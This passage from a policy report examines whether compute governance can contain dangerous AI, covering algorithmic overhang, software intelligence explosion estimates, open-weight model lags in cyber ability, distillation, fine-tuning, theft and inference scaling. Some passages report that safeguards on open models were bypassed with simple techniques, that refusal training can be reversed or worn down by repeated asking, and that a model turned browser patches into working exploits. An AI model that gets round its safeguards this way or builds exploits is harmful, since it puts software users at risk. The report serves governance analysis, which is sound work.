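A machine built for one kind of work may need far less computing power than a whole brain. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed in 2018 that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess better than any human. Such programs have fewer than about 50 million parameters, by Byrnes's estimate, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Natural selection put no pressure on people to be good at chess and little pressure on them to be good at modern science. Christiano thought it conceivable that a system no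 smarter than a crow, if designed for science and engineering, could far outperform people at both, though he said nobody knew how much of the brain such work needs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has said he would not be surprised if human researchers could eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred years or more. Byrnes could find no written justification for this. But compute governance could fail long before AI became that efficient, since gaming PCs are already too common to monitor.

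An AI system can also be dangerous without matching a whole human mind. AlphaFold can work out protein shapes that no person could by thought alone, yet its training took only a ten-thousandth of the computation in the central estimate for a human lifetime. Inspectors therefore cannot use estimates for the brain to decide that a training run is too small to produce a specialised tool that could help design toxins or pathogens.

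## The view that inefficient learning stores up a sudden jump

Algorithmic overhang is ability that existing chips could support but that present learning methods fail to extract. For example, if a brain-like method could train a dangerous system with a hundredth of the compute in today's frontier runs, the chips for it would already exist in large numbers, and only the method would be missing. People who worry about this overhang accept that today's wasteful training runs are easy to see, but they doubt that the safety margin will shrink steadily. A single discovery could remove much of that margin within months, when companies already own far more chips than they need to exploit it.

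### Two kinds of overhang

A hardware overhang is a separate problem that builds up when developers know how to train larger models but something stops them, such as a law, a voluntary pause or a technical fault. Factories keep making chips in the meantime, and once the obstacle is gone, developers can use all of them at once. A decision to lift the law or pause can end a hardware overhang, but an algorithmic overhang ends with an invention, and nobody can schedule that.

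Earlier writers used other names for this idea. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that became MIRI, described a "computing overhang". In their scenario, computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. When somebody writes it, there is enough cheap computing power to run a huge number of copies, and AI systems soon outnumber people.

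The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), fitted the idea into a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare computers lower recalcitrance, because a new system can become more powerful just by spreading to more of them. Bostrom called this a hardware overhang, but in this report's terms it is an algorithmic overhang, because the software was what was missing. He used "algorithm overhang" for better methods that people have designed but not yet applied, and thought it less likely to matter.

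These writers were mainly concerned with running a finished mind on spare machines. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to training. If ten or so H100s are enough to train an AGI, nobody has to build more hardware after the discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive version of the new method to one far beyond human ability. Companies that had bought chips for language models could switch them to the new method straight away.

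### How waste turns into a jump

Suppose an efficient method would need *N* operations to produce a dangerous ability, and the largest developer can put *M* operations into one run. The overhang is *M*/*N*. Until somebody finds the method, *N* stays fixed while *M* grows as the developer buys more chips.

If *N* is 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime, and *M* is the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, the overhang in 2025 was a factor of 500. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, it will reach 12,500 in 2027. Colossus 2 could in principle perform 10^24 operations in about 28 minutes. A learner that had to take in its experience in order, as a child does, could not use so many chips at once, but the cluster's owner could train thousands of variants in parallel.

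Inefficient learning methods force companies to build enormous data centres, which governments can find, but those data centres also make the eventual jump larger when someone finds a more efficient method. Even a government that knew the location and size of every data centre might get no warning of the jump, because the decisive training run could be smaller than dozens of ordinary ones. It would still know who could take the new method furthest.

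The size of such a jump is easier to judge in years of ordinary progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 5*g* each year. A discovery that cuts the compute needed by a factor of *s* then equals log *s* / log(5*g*) years of progress.

| Saving from the discovery | Years of progress if *g* = 3 | Years of progress if *g* = 10 |
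|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10,000-fold | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Two or three years of progress arriving in one training run would be very hard for regulators to handle, but it is a smaller change than the phrase "sudden jump" may suggest. The calculation assumes that a better learner gives developers more of what extra compute already gives them. Much of the disagreement about suddenness is over this assumption. Byrnes would reject it, because he thinks no number of years of scaling language models would be equivalent to the discovery he has in mind.

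### Overhang as an argument against pausing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower, because less spare compute would have piled up. The same reasoning counts against a pause. Suppose governments stop large training runs for a year while chip production and research continue at the rates in the table's last column. The first run after the pause could use five times as much compute and methods ten times as efficient. Developers would return to the old trend almost at once, and nobody would have had the chance to study the intermediate models.

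In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) respond to OpenAI's suggestion that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. They warn that a limit on training but not on research would let companies accumulate methods they are not using. Someone could steal those methods, or one company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic raised a similar objection that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train.

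Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support such a limit. An overhang is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good, and a year of extra work on safety may be worth a faster year later. Governments might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. They add that almost any way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, if companies move chips from research on new abilities to safety work, they can later move them back. Larsen and colleagues prefer to address the overhang by also restricting research on better training methods, as MIRI's draft agreement would.

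Little historical evidence supports the idea that a halted technology quickly returns to its old trend when work resumes. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, looked for cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and concluded that there were none. AI could be an exception, because software can spread to chips that already exist much faster than a shipyard can retool.

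The objection to pausing is also much stronger for hardware overhang than for algorithmic overhang. Training ever larger models keeps a hardware overhang small by using up spare chips, but it doesn't reduce an algorithmic overhang unless it also leads to the better method. Revenue from those models also pays for more chips, which raises *M*. Someone who expects Byrnes's discovery therefore has reason to want fewer chips to exist when it comes, and so to favor limiting chip production, whether or not training is paused.

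### The case for gradual change

Most measured progress has come from many modest improvements. In Patel and Han's experiments with runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The design gains came from many components, none of which was a breakthrough alone. The data and design gains were mostly independent, so developers could adopt each one as it came along.

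The need for large experiments is a further reason to expect gradual change. If a new method's benefits appear only in large runs, its inventors have to test it at larger and larger scales, and other people may notice the chips, the spending or the intermediate models. Researchers limited to small machines during a pause could not build up a stock of such methods. The evidence that gains depend on scale therefore weakens the overhang argument against pausing.

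Surprises are still possible. Patel and Han think better designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, since big training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Extra chips add little until someone removes such an obstacle, and then the chips a company already owns may suddenly become much more useful.

Reasoning models are a recent case of a new method being applied to existing resources. OpenAI's o3, like the earlier o1, had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. As Lorica notes, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the frontier of a similar index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and then continued in a roughly straight line. The most important change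 in training for several years thus produced a steeper slope rather than a single leap. This fits the gradual view fairly well, though reinforcement learning was added to language models and did not replace them.

AI Impacts has looked for sudden leaps across a much wider range of technologies. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) examined 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each leap by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress. Large leaps do happen, but they are rare, and probably rarer than the study suggests because the researchers went looking for them.

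Nuclear weapons, one of the ten, brought roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in explosive power per dollar. The distinction matters for AI because a safety margin depends on how much compute a dangerous ability requires, and a technology can leap in performance without a similar leap in performance per dollar. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the 2012 program that led many researchers to adopt neural networks. Its error rate in recognising images was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though the contest it won had only two earlier years of results.

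By that standard, even the largest discovery in the table, at five years or less, would be too small to count as one of AI Impacts' great leaps. AI would still advance a great deal in five years, so looking for hundred-year leaps is a poor way to find out whether governments would have time to react.

### How far software could go on existing chips

A sudden jump could also come from a rapid series of small improvements rather than one discovery. AI systems could produce such a series if they took over AI research, possibly without any new chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, calls this a software intelligence explosion.

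Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the possible size of the jump in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guessed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI had automated AI research, based partly on how efficiently people learn. They gave a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. The huge range in possible efficiency gains shows how little anyone knows about the limits of software. The scenario still requires a large algorithmic overhang, because the gains have to come from running better software on existing chips.

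Whether progress would feed on itself depends on a quantity that Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. More efficient AI then does more research on the same chips, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, improvements in AI can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress slows.

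Past data may exaggerate *r*, because companies invented new methods and then used them in larger and larger runs. Davidson supposes, for illustration, that sparse models save 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but are four times as efficient at 10^25. Anyone who measures the gain after the scale-up will credit the algorithm with benefits that a researcher with a fixed stock of chips would not get.

Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. He illustrates the correction with a hypothetical company that trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might only match what the old ones achieve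 with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the gain. An *r* of 1.2 would then fall to about 0.9, so if the true value is close to 1, even a small correction could determine whether the estimate is above or below 1. The numbers are illustrative, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which is below the threshold but rising. The feedback from better AI to faster research could also weaken if research runs short of human judgement, data or chips for experiments. These estimates were published in September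 2026, and newer evidence suggests that the feedback is stronger.

That evidence comes mostly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent months investigating Anthropic's research from the inside. Cotra (2026) recounts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. The investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted, but Anthropic redacted their reasons and much of the evidence they found most informative.

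Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the report, calculates how much faster the researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to finding those methods, labour must rise four- to nine-fold, the square of that speed-up. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

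Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that research labour is worthless without extra chips but leaves open a milder version in which chips limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "far from inevitable."

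### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The nearest thing to a test of the overhang idea is a set of measurements that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He disclosed the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on passages from OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. OpenAI measured the models as they were after pretraining, so reinforcement learning does not affect the figures.

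The scale is log-perplexity, on which a perfect predictor would score zero. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

METR fitted the data with a line that changes slope once, in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about an eighth. The same improvement would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Scaling laws give no reason to expect this acceleration, because they predict that loss will fall by less each year when compute grows by a constant factor each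 year and methods stay the same.

The break could still be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised this possibility. The article considers it unlikely but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were. That could hide real progress before 2026, making the first part of the line too flat, but it could not produce the steep fall after February unless the tokens changed again.

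Newer models may also do better on a test made of code simply because they see more code in training. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on 19 open-weight reasoning models. Their losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell closely together, so the choice of code probably matters little. The bent line is less certain than its decimals suggest, because its four parameters were fitted to only 13 models. If the break were entirely an artefact, it would not be evidence for or against overhang, but a real acceleration of uncertain size seems more likely.

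Larger training runs are the simplest explanation, but OpenAI's own history makes it hard to believe that they are the whole explanation. If they were, there would be no sign of algorithmic overhang, and the case for compute governance would be strong, because ability would still depend on the number of chips. GPT-4.5's reported training time and chips imply 6 to 29 times the compute of GPT-4. By the figures in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, its loss was about 0.876, against 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o and the models built on it. GPT-4's loss was similar to theirs, so the extra compute seems to have lowered the loss by less than 0.03. At that rate, a fall of 0.12 would take more than a thousand times as much compute, and OpenAI cannot have added that in nine months. The estimate is crude, and GPT-4.5 may have made unusually poor use of its chips.

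The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI's pretraining in general had been going badly. The company had failed to scale it up for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. The next big improvement came five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for further scale-ups. On this account, OpenAI fixed its technical problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research and started using idle computing power, all within a few months. gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the explanation that others must improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

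If gw is right, the record shows an overhang being released. Part of it was hardware overhang, since OpenAI already had the chips but a fault had kept it from using them well for pretraining. The backlog of methods matches what Bostrom called algorithm overhang. The release was fast but not instantaneous, because each new model still took months to train. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare chips, loss should return to roughly its earlier rate of decline.

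If AI-assisted research explains the break, the consequences would be more lasting. It would mean that a shortage of skilled labour had been keeping methods from improving, and that AI can now supply that labour and draw more and more ability from chips already installed. The timing fits only in part, because a model released in February or March 2026 relied on research from the preceding years, when AI could help much less. AI is therefore a weak explanation for the start of the break and a better one for its continuation. METR's findings at Anthropic indirectly support this explanation, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's doubling was the speed-up from large-scale reasoning training, which had reached OpenAI a year earlier. That could account for Anthropic's rising capability scores but not for OpenAI's falling pretraining loss.

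gw's account is the best explanation for the abrupt start, and AI assistance may have added to it since. The two lead to different expectations for 2027. A used-up backlog would show as a slower fall in loss, while Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as that year, with AI contributing to them. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, and it falls over time too, but Anthropic measures loss on different data, so only the shapes are comparable. The missing piece is the training compute behind each point, which Raschka would also like to see. With it, outsiders could work out how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better use of the same chips.

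## Whether dangerous ability still requires a large training run of one's own

People can use a dangerous model without having trained it, whether the compute needed to train one falls slowly or suddenly. A company in another country may have trained the model and given it away, or a thief may have copied it. Even if every dangerous model began with a very large training run, that would offer limited protection if most people who could misuse the model never needed a large cluster of their own.

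### One run, many copies

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The best open-weight models have about one terabyte of parameters. Anyone could download that in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection, and 13 H100s have enough memory to hold it. The strict agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would still let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

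A training run occupies a large site for weeks or months, but it produces a file that can spread without another operation of that size. Training itself creates many copies, because developers keep instances of the model on different chips and save checkpoints along the way. If a government later decides the model is too dangerous to exist, the developer can delete it but cannot prove to a rival state that no copy survives. The government would then have to watch every cluster able to run the model, which Barnett considers much harder than watching the few that could train it.

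### Models that anyone can download

The easiest way to get a capable model without training one is to wait for a developer to publish it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the wait as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters in November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

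Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

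For compute governance, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous skills matters more than how far they lag in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

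The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar lag in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and in simulated network attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks and one that was almost seven months older on the 32-step attack. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

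General scores can hide a larger gap in a particular skill. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure when its parameters came out. Yet in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it well below the newest closed models at cyberattacks.

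Claude Mythos Preview is a practical example of a lag of this length. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, programs that break into software through its flaws, entirely without help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's scores also put GLM-5.3 only slightly below Mythos Preview.

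Using such a model for a single attack takes so little computing that people watching for large training runs wouldn't notice it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent 16 H100s for about 31 hours.

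Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that someone using the Firefox exploits would still have to get a victim to visit a malicious website. A surge of critical vulnerabilities in October made him doubt the word "fine", but he still expects expensive and difficult repairs rather than a disaster (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

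The evidence so far mostly supports him. But it concerns how much harm this level of ability does, not how quickly people can get it, and stronger models may follow the same path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. If the lag measured in July holds, by mid-2027 people will be able to download a model that can do the same. But AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

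### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can reproduce some of the results of a large training run in a much smaller one. The student can train on the teacher's successes alone, without the many failed attempts of reinforcement learning. If the developer has the teacher's parameters, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

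Suppose a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and has 100 billion active parameters. It writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a student with 30 billion active parameters trains on them once:

writing: 2 × 10^11 parameters × 10^11 tokens = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

training: 6 × (3 × 10^10 parameters) × 10^11 tokens = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is less than a two-thousandth of the teacher's training compute. At the speed assumed earlier, 11 H100s could finish the work in 100 days, though the developer would need more chips in practice because they work less efficiently when they generate text. The calculation also assumes that the student starts from a pretrained model, which the developer could download.

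The student in this example falls below compute thresholds unless the law also counts the compute used to train the teacher, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Under their rule, a company that trained the teacher itself would have to add the teacher's full 10^26 FLOP to the student's total. If another developer had published the teacher for free, the company would count only its own compute, about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Casper and colleagues exempt open models because outsiders often cannot find out how much compute was used to train them, and because their abilities are already available to everyone.

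The exemption would tempt companies to publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute already used to train it. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting models that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Formal partners would count as one developer, so dividing the work between them would not lower the total. A company that buys answers from a rival's closed model would estimate the compute used to produce them. The rule appears to count that compute, but not the rival's original training run. Because such estimates are uncertain, Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for money spent, which auditors can check from invoices.

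These rules would make it harder for a company to understate its own effort, but the resulting compute counts are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Two identical student models would have counts that differ by a factor of more than 2,000 if one learned from a teacher model trained in-house and the other from a teacher downloaded for free. Counting every teacher's compute would remove the discrepancy, but it would also put a university group that distilled a public model in the same legal category as a frontier company.

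Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than in general. A plausible reason is that closed models usually refuse to write exploits, so their answers contain few examples for a student model to learn from. A student trained on the answers of an open-weight model with weak safeguards would not face this obstacle.

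### Adapting a released model

Someone with a model's parameters can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This usually takes about 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, according to Heim and Koessler. Undoing a model's safeguards can take even less. AISI notes that anyone with the parameters can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its testers did not need to do this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when it occasionally refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to make it comply.

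GLM-5.3 shows that further training can also add dangerous abilities without a new pretraining run. Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to training after pretraining, on the same base model, in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In June, GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from the previous November and February at cyber tasks. GLM-5.3, released two months later, roughly matched closed models from March and April. The comparison is rough because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests.

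Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone modify it, so other developers could have started from the same model. They would still have needed Z.ai's methods and perhaps a good deal of computing, since the company describes its work as "scaling" this later training. The case is therefore stronger evidence that developers can skip pretraining than that the later training takes little computing.

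*Beyond Training* describes two related ways to stay under a compute threshold, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a small trained model so that the bigger one does not have to learn everything from scratch. Casper and colleagues mention a possible legal answer from a Californian bill that failed in 2024. The bill would have set a second threshold for further training of a model that had already passed the first. Such a rule could work for companies that report their training, but it would not help a regulator find an individual with a dozen chips.

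### Stolen parameters

Theft gives an attacker the developer's current model, possibly before its release, so the attacker may not lag behind the developer. Barnett takes this seriously because parameters are easy to copy, not because of a record of past thefts. A file of about a terabyte is small for a data centre, and even tamper-proof training logs would not rule out an attacker extracting the parameters from the hardware. The developer might also secretly keep a copy after promising to delete the model, which would be easier than stealing one from outside.

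If a thief shares a model's parameters with only a few people, police or intelligence agencies might still stop further sharing, though they could not be sure they had found every copy. If the thief publishes the parameters, governments are in the same position as after an open-weight release. A compute threshold can help if it triggers security requirements before training is finished, since the parameters may already have been stolen by the time later requirements take effect.

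### More computing when a model runs

The remaining route is to train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each problem, either by writing out more reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing the best. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. Its neural network alone had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the program used the same trained network to search through possible moves before each turn, its rating rose to 5,185, far above any human's.

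More inference compute could let a model trained below a compute threshold perform like one trained above it. As a rough guide for language models, Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 700 times the usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

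Ord also sees limits to this substitution. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many methods also eventually stop improving no matter how long the model runs, and researchers then need time to find ones that can use the extra compute.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is a common example. According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, its developer trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European Union's threshold, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. About 1,000 H100s could do that much training in 100 days. The case shows that a model below the threshold could match a leading one, but not that inference compute made up for the smaller training run. Because o1 also reasoned at length before answering, better training methods may explain why DeepSeek needed so little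 training compute.

Defenders of compute governance can reply that heavy inference needs chips too. Barnett thinks that if a model is dangerous only with heavy inference, people may be able to run it that way only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Most AI chips are also in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

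How well this argument works depends on how many answers someone needs. Ostrovsky estimated that an ordinary chatbot answer takes 10^14 FLOP, so an answer with 700 times as much computing takes 7 × 10^16. One H100 could do that in about three minutes at the speed assumed for training. A million such answers would keep about 20 H100s busy for 100 days, and a billion would need about 20,000. Generating text is less efficient than training, so the real times and chip counts would be higher, but they would still grow with the number of answers. A company replacing its whole research staff with AI might therefore need a visible cluster, while someone who needs one good answer, or a few thousand, would not.

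The computing used to run a model may be hard to detect even when the total is large. Chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but chips answering separate questions don't, so they can be in separate buildings. Caparelli Piochi points out that AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times for a single task, can together use far more compute than the model's training did. That computing could be spread over many sites and customers, and would look much like ordinary commercial use.

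Inference scaling also helps governments, because if a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of computing on each task, a downloaded or stolen copy is less useful to someone with few chips. Ord therefore expects open-weight releases and theft to matter less if most new ability comes from longer running times. The Firefox attacks, for which $1,000 was enough, suggest that this protection is still weak in cybersecurity.

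### Which routes still depend on a large first run

Open-weight release and theft always start with a model that somebody else has trained. Distillation and fine-tuning usually do too, when the aim is frontier ability at low cost. Governing the original training run therefore still helps with all of these routes, and it may be the last chance to act while only one organisation has the model. But knowing about the run doesn't stop the model from spreading. Conditions on the developer would have to cover security and, for sufficiently dangerous models, release of the weights.

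One country's rules would not be enough either. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both come from Chinese developers, and people anywhere can use them regardless of American or European laws on training. No government can recall them. People will still be able to fine-tune them and use their outputs to train other models, and both uses will become more effective as methods improve. A limit on new training runs would therefore restrict only the abilities that future models add to those already available.

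Using extra inference compute does not require anyone to do a large training run, because a developer can start with a model trained below the threshold. Small specialised models such as AlphaFold do not require one either, nor would the efficient learning method that Byrnes expects. Governing the largest runs does little about any of these, except where it slows the research that makes them possible.

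Combining inference with distillation could blur the distinction between training a model and using it. A developer might run a modest model for a long time on each problem, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and then repeat this with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way until it reached a plateau after 40 days. Ord thinks language models might do the same, though it is uncertain how far the method would work on questions whose answers no program can check. Each round could stay below a compute threshold, and much of the computing would look like ordinary use of a finished model. To catch this, regulators would have to add up the compute across all the rounds, including the compute used to write the training data.

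## Why training data is a weaker point of control than chips

Some dangerous training runs may be too small for anyone to notice, but governments might still prevent them by withholding the data they need. This is close to hopeless for the web text used to train chatbots, because anyone can already get it. It is more promising for small, specialised datasets, such as laboratory measurements on dangerous viruses. Models trained on such data also tend to need little compute, so people watching for large clusters would miss them.

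### Files compared with chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips governable. Ordinary training data is weak on all four, because it is hard to detect, withhold and measure, and it has many suppliers.

Storing text takes no special building or power supply. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages that Hugging Face released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens, nearly the 17 trillion that a model with a trillion parameters would process in a run of 10^26 FLOP. FineWeb takes up about 44 terabytes, so it fits on a few hard drives and can be downloaded in about ten hours over a ten-gigabit connection.

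Data is also hard to restrict, because anyone who has it can share a copy and keep the original. A government could order Hugging Face to take down the FineWeb dataset, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. New web pages are not much easier to withhold, since a crawler can be made to look like an ordinary browser.

Anyone can count tokens, but a token count is much less informative than a chip count. Patel and Han showed in experiments that two datasets of equal size can differ greatly in value. A token count also doesn't show what the text is about, and the dangerous part may be a tiny share of it.

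Data also has no bottleneck like ASML, TSMC or Nvidia. Millions of people write the text on the web, and models can now generate more, including the worked solutions used in distillation. Data that developers commission from experts comes from fewer suppliers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the market for companies that pay people to label data or grade models' answers was worth $5 billion in 2023. But a developer that cannot buy from those companies can hire the experts directly.

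| Property | AI chips | Web text and code | Unpublished specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large clusters need buildings and power | Fits on a few hard drives | Files are easy to hide, but the laboratory work behind them is less so |
| Excludable | The owner can refuse a customer or unplug the machine | Copies are already everywhere | The holder can refuse access until a copy leaks |
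| Quantifiable | Speed and hours limit the size of a run | Token counts miss quality and subject | Experts can sort it by subject, though its value is hard to measure |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies | Millions of authors, and models too | Relatively few laboratories |

### Why pathogen data may be an exception

The case for data controls is strongest in biology. A protein language model learns from proteins' amino acid sequences, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Researchers use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, which helps them design medicines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

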